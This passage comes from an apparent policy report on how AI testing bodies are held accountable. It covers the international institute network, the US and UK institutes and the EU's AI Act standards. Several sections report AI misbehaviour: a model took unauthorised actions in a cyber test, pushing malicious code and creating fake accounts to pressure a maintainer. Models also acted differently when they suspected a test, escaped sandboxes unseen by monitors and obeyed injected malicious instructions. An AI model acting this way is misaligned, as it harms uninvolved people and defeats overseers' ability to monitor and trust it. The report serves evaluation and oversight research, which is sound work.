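- the uncertainty and other limits of the results;
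- any potential conflicts of interest.

They should withhold datasets that could help someone build a weapon, details of successful jailbreaks, and test questions that developers might use to train their next model. The paper distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies may get sensitive details under controls, and developers may need a full account of the weaknesses in their models. Members of the network are among the trusted bodies that could receive jailbreak methods. Peer review therefore has an advantage in this field, because peers could examine evidence that would be unsafe to make public.

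But the paper is one member's proposal and does not bind the rest. The earlier joint reports also fall short of what it proposes. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language tests but do not say which score belongs to which. Seah and colleagues identify the models in the agent tests only by letters and brief descriptions. Anonymity may have made it easier to concentrate on methods, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly and users from learning how their model did.

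### When two institutes get different scores

Suppose two institutes test the same model, each using its own set of 200 comparable tasks, and one scores it at 52 per cent and the other at 61 per cent. Before either accuses the other of a mistake, they should calculate how large a gap chance alone could produce.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one random set of tasks to another. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the difference between two separate scores, the calculation is

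√(0.52 × 0.48/200 + 0.61 × 0.39/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The 9-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, short of the roughly two that statisticians commonly require to call a gap significant, so it may well be due to chance. If each institute had used 1,000 tasks and got the same scores, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points and the gap would be 4.1 standard errors, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would reduce the standard error less than 1,000 different tasks would, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

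Measurement laboratories use a related figure, often written *E*ₙ, to compare their results. Each laboratory states an expanded uncertainty, usually twice its standard error, which gives a range likely to contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The score is

*E*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results and *U*₁ and *U*₂ their expanded uncertainties. A value between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Ignoring the sign, the two institutes get 0.9 with 200 tasks each, which is acceptable, and 2.0 with 1,000 tasks each, which is not.

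Two institutes can get an acceptable score even if one or both are wrong. They might share a mistake, or have used so few tasks that almost any two results would count as consistent. An institute could also make its results look compatible with everyone else's by claiming a large uncertainty. Reviewers should therefore check whether the stated uncertainty is small enough for the decision that depends on the test.

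The calculation changes if both institutes use the same 200 tasks. Their results are then linked, since a hard task is likely to defeat the model in both places, and the formula for separate samples no longer applies. They need a paired test, which looks only at the tasks where their results differ. The first institute's score means 104 successes and the second's means 122, a difference of 18. Two cases show why the pairing matters:

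- If 22 tasks succeeded only at the second institute and 4 only at the first, the results differ on 26 tasks. The test statistic is 18/√26, or about 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
- If 60 succeeded only at the second and 42 only at the first, they differ on 102 tasks. The statistic is 18/√102, or about 1.8, which may be chance.

Using the same tasks also helps the institutes find out why their results differ. In the first case, they can read the transcripts of the 26 tasks to see whether one institute used a better prompt, a different version of the model or a stricter judge. They cannot work out from statistics which institute is right. Under the network's guidance, scoring criteria should always be the same in a comparison, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Two competent institutes may then get different scores because one was better at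 drawing out the model's abilities.

### What members can do about one another

In the network's published exercises and guidance documents, no member formally reviews another's methods or independence, though members may have done so in private. The closest they have come in public is rerunning parts of a joint test and checking some of Singapore's annotations, on tests designed for the purpose. No exercise re-examined an evaluation that a member had carried out for its own government, although those evaluations are more likely to affect a minister's decision.

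Peers would find it harder to review an institute's independence than its methods. If a minister pressed an institute to soften a finding, its peers might notice only if they had the same access to the model and had run a similar test. Canada's disclosure paper asks evaluators to reveal their relationship with the developer or deployer of a system, but it does not mention their relationship with their own government, which may be the more important conflict of interest for a state institute.

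A bad verdict would have few formal consequences. Members could criticise an institute, stop sharing sensitive material with it or leave it out of joint work. They could do much the same if one withdrew or stopped publishing, but the published documents contain no procedure for this, and no equivalent of the US nuclear regulator could make a member cooperate again. Such pressure would probably have less effect on the US, whose methods and software the others use. The July 2025 cybersecurity tests used a version of Cybench that CAISI had created, even though the US took no part.

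People outside the network can read its reports, and some companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting. But the network has not published a procedure for outsiders to demand an answer from it as a whole. A citizen who objects to a joint test would have to approach a national government or parliament, which can question only its own institute. People in countries outside the network lack even that route. For example, the institutes tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, and the automated judges were especially unreliable in those languages.

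*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) anticipated this problem before the network first met. It rated standard-setting by a similar group of like-minded governments high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy, because so few countries would take part. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the institutes with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 UN member states established. The panel could bring in countries that the network leaves out and ask why the institutes measure some risks and not others. But the panel is also made up of experts, and it could do little to check the answers unless the institutes shared their evidence.

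## The US and UK government AI testing institutes

The US and UK governments each set up an AI testing institute in 2023 without first asking their legislatures to pass a law. Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. In 2026, the UK institute published a detailed account of a serious failure in its own testing, while the US institute stopped publishing its model assessments because officials told it to.

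### Mandates and money

The US body became known as CAISI in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center tests American and foreign models, manages voluntary agreements with developers and is supposed to coordinate federal agencies' work on AI risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute assigns it these tasks.

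The UK institute also exists by executive decision. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, moving from general AI safety towards national security. Bias, discrimination and wider social harms fell outside its scope.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year federal loan. It estimates that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) uses the lower US figure and puts the UK budget at about eight times the US budget. Both ratios imply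 a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

CAISI is small but has had very able staff. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots, was its head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety practices across OpenAI, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Few people know as much about AI safety, but his roles at both CAISI and OpenAI call for clear rules about which of CAISI's work he may advise on.

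### The DeepSeek evaluation

In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built with universities and federal agencies.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the official release as reposted by EIN Presswire, reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared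 with 8 per cent for the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI was much more cautious, calling its results preliminary and saying its measurements had methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. It also warned that including a model in the report was not a claim that the model was superior "on any specific task or in general". Lutnick's summary is very hard to reconcile with that warning.

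Experts had more specific grounds for objecting. CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, which doesn't show how the other three American models compared. MeriTalk reported this as DeepSeek's models costing 35 per cent more, but the finding means that the best DeepSeek model cost about 54 per cent more than the American one. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That result depends on someone's judgement of which narratives were misleading, so people outside the US government need to check findings of this kind.

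Other researchers could download DeepSeek's models and repeat the public tests, but not the private ones. CAISI had answered such objections only in advance, through general disclaimers. To answer them more fully, it would have had to correct the impression its own minister had given, which would be difficult for a small unit in his department.

### The halt to publication

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. In May, White House officials had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

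In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to play a bigger part in model testing. CAISI kept testing models for the government.

Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed assessment of them might help an attacker. That risk could justify officials withholding parts of a report, but it is a weaker reason to withhold every report, since readers could still learn from a summary which dangers the testers had looked for and how serious those dangers were.

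Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, also became CAISI's acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. They had not resumed by November. That month the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

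NIST had withheld awkward findings before. In October 2024, researchers at a two-day exercise it organised at a security conference found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, as well as weaknesses in a government standard meant to help companies assess such systems. NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it after the change of president, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). The researchers had in effect peer-reviewed the standard, but companies that might have used it could not read the report.

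Hierarchical accountability, in Grant and Keohane's sense, worked at CAISI in 2026 because the center obeyed an instruction from its superiors. But obeying it deprived Congress, other experts and the public of the reports they needed to judge the center's work.

### Closeness to the executive

The Associated Press cites the argument that a closer link with the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had little influence when it was further from the White House. It appears to have tested the technology only days before the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. Transformer concludes that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between officials and advisers who had influence with the president.

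The UK institute is a better example of close ties to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. It has continued to publish despite these ties, so testers can evidently be close to government and still publish. But a future British government could give it the same instruction that CAISI received, and no statute would prevent this.

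A link to the White House also affects what superiors want to hear. In the autumn Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the US ahead in AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Officials trying to keep the US ahead may welcome a report on the weaknesses of Chinese models more than one on the dangers of American models. The centre had not received the money by November, when its annual allocation was still $10 million.

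### Who objected, and what a law would have changed

Other countries' institutes seem not to have protested publicly about CAISI's silence. AISI, the UK institute, announced a partnership with Germany at the end of June, a month after one with Australia, according to its publication list. AISI also has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI on sharing research and testing. If AISI had withheld its own results in protest, it would have punished CAISI's testers for their superiors' decision, and the UK might have lost whatever it still received in return.

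OpenAI was more vocal. It told officials that CAISI mattered, and in June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. It probably also had self-interested reasons. Developers already had working relationships with CAISI, and security officials who disliked a model might delay its release. CAISI is in an uncomfortable position if its strongest defenders include the companies it tests, even if those companies are right.

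Some members of Congress want to put the centre into law. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, argued in January that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency. The House science committee unanimously approved his bill, H.R. 9363, on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

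Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". The full House had not voted on the bill by then. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

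A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or give its work to someone else. It would not by itself have protected Burns's job or kept the reports coming, because an agency with a legal basis and a secure budget can still take orders about whom it employs and what it releases. Congress would also need to limit the grounds for dismissing a director and require publication. A sensible publication duty might set a deadline for a public summary of each evaluation and let the centre send sensitive details to a congressional committee instead. An official who wanted to hold back a summary would then have to give the committee reasons.

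Congress already had the power to ask questions, but the centre was still not publishing three months after Congress began asking them. Congress's most obvious sanction is to cut funding, but that would weaken the testers without affecting the officials who silenced them. By summoning Cairncross to explain the instruction, Congress would have questioned someone who could reverse it.

### What the UK institute publishes

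Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. These mentions show that developers take the institute's work seriously, though developers decide what goes into the cards.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests and covers more than 30 systems. In one comparison, testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, about 40 times as long. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government said it planned to make the report a regular publication and stressed that the report did not make policy recommendations. The institute has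 also released Inspect, its testing software, and in June 2026 it published more of the code behind its evaluations. Other experts can use this code to repeat a test or look for faults in it.

Readers of this record may not know when a developer has refused to provide a model before release because, as Rost points out, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Parliamentary committees have questioned the institute's mandate and independence, but they can hardly ask about a refusal they have not heard of. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, could examine the institute's spending and its records of access, but it would need outside experts to judge the tests themselves.

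A harder test of the institute's openness came in July 2026, when it lost control of models during a cybersecurity evaluation. It had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

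Within about a week the institute published a 35-page technical report on the incident. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called it "admirably thorough" and compared it favourably with OpenAI's report on a similar incident. It also asked why, four days after OpenAI had disclosed that incident, the institute had been running such tests without better monitoring. The institute had raised some of these questions itself. It later tightened its security and, in October, published a second investigation alongside Anthropic's separate one.

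This is a good example of accountability to experts. The institute explained what had happened, outsiders could criticise it, and it changed its practice. But the institute published voluntarily, and Anthropic, which had the best access to the model, was also the company whose product had misbehaved. The maintainer of the software project, who had never agreed to take part, depended on the institute and Anthropic for an explanation.

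The two institutes' positions in late 2026 can be set against the report's five questions:

| Question | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand an explanation? | The Commerce Department, the White House and Congress | Ministers and parliamentary committees |
| What do outsiders see? | No new model assessments since June 2026 | Trend reports, test results, software and incident reports |
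| Can they press further? | Congress can, so far with little result | Committees can; experts can also rerun some tests |
| What follows from a bad verdict? | A new director, new orders or a changed budget | Changed practice, a new mandate or a changed budget |
| Can the public find out and act? | Mostly through the press and Congress | Through publications and Parliament, but not about refused access |

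### Rating the UK institute

Rost assessed six arrangements for governing AI, including the UK institute, on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. He rated the institute's accountability adequate and its legitimacy strained. His test of accountability comes from Bovens and resembles Papadopoulos's three steps: information, debate and judgement with consequences. Accountability is adequate if all three are present and any gaps leave the core function intact. It is strained if one is substantially impaired, for example because information "depends on self-reporting", and failing if one is absent.

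The rating depends on who is supposed to be accountable. When Rost applies the same test to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he mainly asks whether makers of medical devices answer to the FDA, which can recall their products. For the British institute, most of his favourable evidence concerns whether it answers to Parliament and the public. If he had asked whether AI developers answer to the institute, the rating would have been much worse. Developers choose what to share and the institute cannot impose consequences on them, which is a failing result by his own criteria.

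The institute's own accountability is closer to Rost's rating. Ministers can replace its leaders, change its mandate or cut its budget, and committees can question it. But outsiders learn about its work mainly from what it chooses to publish, and under Rost's criteria, reliance on self-reporting counts as a sign of strain. This rating is not among the three, out of 36, that he lists as borderline, but it probably should be.

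To judge legitimacy, he asks whether an arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. But his indicators also give weight to democratic authorisation, and his first piece of evidence against the institute is that no legislation created it. An Act of Parliament could improve its rating without making its reasons any easier to accept. The narrowing of its mandate seems a stronger ground for the rating, since someone worried about bias in AI systems may reasonably ask why the government's testers no longer study it.

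Rost acknowledges that he made all the ratings alone and that another analyst might disagree. His framework still helps separate two kinds of weakness. CAISI had much the same legal position as the UK institute, but it barely met the information condition once it stopped publishing. The UK institute's rating of adequate therefore describes its current behaviour and does not guarantee that this behaviour will continue.

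### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. An institute's peers could not remove this problem, even if the institute were independent and published everything. In December 2026 the UK institute, AISI, reported on this and related problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test.

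A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an institute runs a model *n* times and sees no misconduct. The highest true rate of misconduct that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 1,000 runs, *p* is about 0.3 per cent, which is reassuring. But if the model considered in 960 of those runs that it might be facing a test, only the other 40 resemble ordinary use in this respect, and for 40 runs *p* is about 7 per cent. Even that may be too optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. On the other hand, the model may have dismissed the possibility or behaved the same way regardless, in which case the 960 runs are also good evidence. The 96 per cent figure is not enough to determine which is true.

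A second institute could repeat the test and get the same result, but if the model recognised both tests, the matching results would prove little. The other findings make checking harder still. In the technical report behind them, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. For instance, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Reviewers who rely on a model's written reasoning have less to read when it can solve such problems without any.

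In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs, even though the institute had switched off its safeguards, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs.

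Evaluators also disagree about how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. The UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident. They differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's own audit found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

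In one case, OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they detected signs of a test. It compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seemed to depend heavily on what a model identified as the test's purpose. When it correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Its success rate fell to 22.8 per cent when it identified the purpose as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions.

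Tests are still useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help to rank them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

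Good behaviour in tests is much harder to interpret. The most direct check is to compare test results with what models do in real use, as OpenAI did. But developers hold the records of real use, so a government institute, or a peer reviewing its work, could repeat the comparison only if a developer agreed to share them.

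## European technical standards for the AI Act

A European technical standard can change a company's legal position, whereas a report from the UK or US testing institute is not binding. EN 18286, the first standard cited under the AI Act, describes how a company should organise the development, testing and monitoring of high-risk AI systems. Experts on the JTC 21 committee wrote it and did most of their work in private.

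### From request to citation

The Commission's request of May 2023 covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and quality management. European standards bodies normally adopt an international standard if a suitable one exists. ISO and the IEC, their global counterparts, published ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI later that year. The Commission compared it with the Act and ruled it out.

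Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), explain that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to an organisation's operations, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Officials objected to the international standard, and members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that they had objected too. A JTC 21 working group, led by an association of small businesses, developed EN 18286 instead, using ISO/IEC 42001 as a starting point.

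About a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. EN 18286 was almost ready for public comment that October. The Commission announced the citation a year later, nearly three and a half years after its original request.

The European Commission described most of the duties in this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

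| Step | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | CEN and CENELEC, which may refuse | What the standards must cover, and by when |
| Drafting | CEN and CENELEC | The Commission, every six months | Their progress, and how they have involved small firms and civil society |
| Enquiry | JTC 21 | National standards bodies, and anyone who comments through them | What the draft requires, and how it will deal with comments |
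| Formal vote | JTC 21 | National standards bodies | Why the final text deserves approval |
| Assessment | CEN and CENELEC | The Commission | How the standard meets the Act and the request |
| Citation | The Commission | The European Parliament and member states, which may object | Why the standard should stay in the Official Journal |
| Use | A company | Market surveillance authorities | That it has followed the standard |

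National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, collect comments during the enquiry and then vote. Larger countries' votes count for more. Companies, campaign groups and individual experts have no vote of their own at this stage. A 2022 law lets only national bodies take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI, the telecoms standards body, than the organisations that represent all stakeholders.

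The Commission often uses outside consultants to assess finished standards, but it chose its own staff for the AI Act. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, others should be able to repeat its tests, and its requirements should apply to a product, not to the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The last criterion suits a standard for toys or lifts better than one for quality management, which is mainly about the company.

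### Why a voluntary standard acts almost like law

A company that doesn't follow EN 18286 must show another way that it meets the Act's quality management rules. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that this usually costs more and takes longer. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which reverses the burden of proof, and for certain high-risk systems it can also check its own compliance instead of going to an outside assessor. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that harmonised standards are practically compulsory for firms that want to stay competitive.

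The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 covers quality management, so a company that follows it must still show by other means that its data are good enough and that people can oversee the system properly. A company can also be well organised and still produce a recruitment system that rejects too many qualified applicants.

A company that follows a standard gains a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission has cited that standard. European standards bodies adopt many international standards. In November 2026, a Chinese regulator announced that the EU had adopted a Chinese-led one on data quality for AI, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. Adoption alone does not create the presumption.

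### Who takes part

JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, which makes it the largest technical committee in CEN and CENELEC. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of who employs them. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official figures and that the membership list on the committee's online platform leaves out professional affiliations.

The best available figure on the make-up of JTC 21's experts comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That would leave industry with less than half, but the Commission gave neither a response rate nor a percentage for each group, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. It is also unclear whether a consultant with technology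 industry clients would count as independent.

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says that a few large companies dominate the work. This could be true even if the Commission's figure is correct, because a large company can pay several employees to attend every meeting and draft text between meetings. The Commission replies that the work needs industrial expertise and that companies are the standards' main users.

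EU law gives a special right to take part to four organisations, which represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses. The EU pays them about €4.2 million a year in total for their work on all standards, not just those on AI. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while the environmental organisation, ECOS, mostly monitors the work. A trade union representative has led the inclusiveness group since it began.

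These organisations have no such right at ISO and the IEC, where some committees have rejected applications from the environmental, trade union and small business groups. This matters in Europe because JTC 21's programme includes about 20 of the international AI committee's standards. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that its standardisation request contained clear provisions on how international and European standards should fit together. Those provisions can keep out an unsuitable international standard, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001, but they don't give trade unions a say in how ISO writes its standards.

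### Engineers and fundamental rights

Standards have long helped companies show that products such as toys and machines are safe. Gornet and Maxwell write that the EU had never before used them to show that a product respects fundamental rights. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment, but not rights. The AI Act aims to protect people from discrimination, among other things, so a standard on bias may have to turn that aim into something a company can measure.

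Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. A recruitment system selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so it selects 400 men and 240 women. It would pass a test that required equal selection rates for qualified men and women. It would fail a test that required the selection rate for all women to be at least 80 per cent of the rate for all men, because it selects 24 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, a ratio of 60 per cent. An engineer can calculate both results, but choosing between the tests means deciding what fairness requires.

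Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to judge them. They still think standards can encourage good practice. Their objection applies more strongly to a fixed pass mark for bias than to EN 18286, which deals mainly with a company's procedures. But a purely procedural standard might let each company choose its own measure of fairness, and companies have an even weaker claim than JTC 21 to make that choice for everyone.

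The standards bodies defend their procedures as inclusive. CEN and CENELEC (2025) point to the range of people on JTC 21, a public enquiry open to all stakeholders, and decisions by consensus, which means that experts keep working on a text until no important group still has a serious objection. National delegations also prevent a company from simply buying votes. These are real safeguards, and few of the private evaluators that test AI models offer anything similar. But the delegations represent national standards bodies, which are mostly private associations, so they do not represent voters as a national parliament would.

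CEN and CENELEC also weakened some of these safeguards when the work fell behind. In October 2025 they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts who were already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would make final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If national bodies supported the draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

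A civil society group could therefore find a serious flaw in a draft during the enquiry, and companies could still gain legal protection by following the flawed version. National bodies can prevent this by opposing the draft, but a body that supports most of a standard may be reluctant to delay all of it over one clause. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary.

### Two court rulings and an Ombudsman's inquiry

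In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private organisations write them. It also emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting and check the finished standards. The Commission later revised its template for requesting standards and wrote new guidance for the officials who decide whether to cite them in the Official Journal. It also moved the citations to the part of the journal that contains legislation.

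In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups sought free access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the grounds for refusing access. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law, so anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from it.

The Commission argues that this right applies only once a standard is cited. It says that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, and that it would have to refuse to release them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public interest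 might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. People who want to influence a standard need these documents most while the experts are still writing it.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude employees of AI companies and deprive JTC 21 of their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the whole rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since experts could name their employers and clients without giving up their seats. Under the current code of conduct for meetings, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

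Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. Her decision supports the Commission's claim that it supervises the experts properly. She also called for more openness, but neither the decision nor that call gives the public access to the experts' discussions.

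### How the Commission steers the committee

The Commission formally has no right to interfere in the technical content of a standard once CEN and CENELEC have accepted its request. To find out how much control it has in practice, Hennessy and Mügge examined more than 50 documents and interviewed ten people, including policymakers, members of standards committees and civil society representatives. The interviews were off the record, so other researchers can't check them.

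They found that the Commission could influence the work in several ways. It negotiates the terms of a request before issuing it, helps fund the standards bodies and can refuse to cite their standards. It has also become much more involved in JTC 21 than it usually is in such committees. Seven of its officials have registered as observers, who may speak but not vote, and five of them work in the part of the AI Office that supervises compliance with the Act. They explain the law to the experts and warn them about problems that would prevent citation.

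Experts drafting the standards have a strong reason to listen to the AI Office, because the part of the Office that advises them also helps to assess the finished standards. Its advice can save them years of work on a text that the Commission would reject. However, officials may then be judging a standard that they helped to shape, and they could find it awkward to reject a text that follows their advice. An outside assessor would be more independent, but probably less familiar with the Act.

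Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act. The researchers had few sources, so they treated this claim cautiously. A Commission policymaker told them that knowledge and good arguments win in these meetings, not political pressure. If that is right, the meetings resemble Sabel and Zeitlin's dynamic accountability, although an official who can block the final text has an advantage in any argument.

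ETSI's experience shows how far the Commission may go in putting pressure on a standards body. The Commission publicly criticised ETSI's voting system, threatened to change the law, and gave ETSI only a secondary role in the AI request. ETSI then changed its rules so that national bodies would decide on harmonised standards. The 2022 law required much the same change, so it is hard to tell how much the criticism alone achieved.

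Hennessy and Mügge call the October 2025 measures at CEN and CENELEC unprecedented. They argue that the Commission went well beyond its proper role if its pressure led to them. The Commission has said that it urged the two organisations to deal with the delays, but not that it asked for these measures. Several national bodies voiced concern. The episode shows why it is difficult to rely on both the Commission and expert peers for control, since the Commission can tighten its own control only by reducing the time experts have to hold one another to account.

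### Common specifications and the cost of delay

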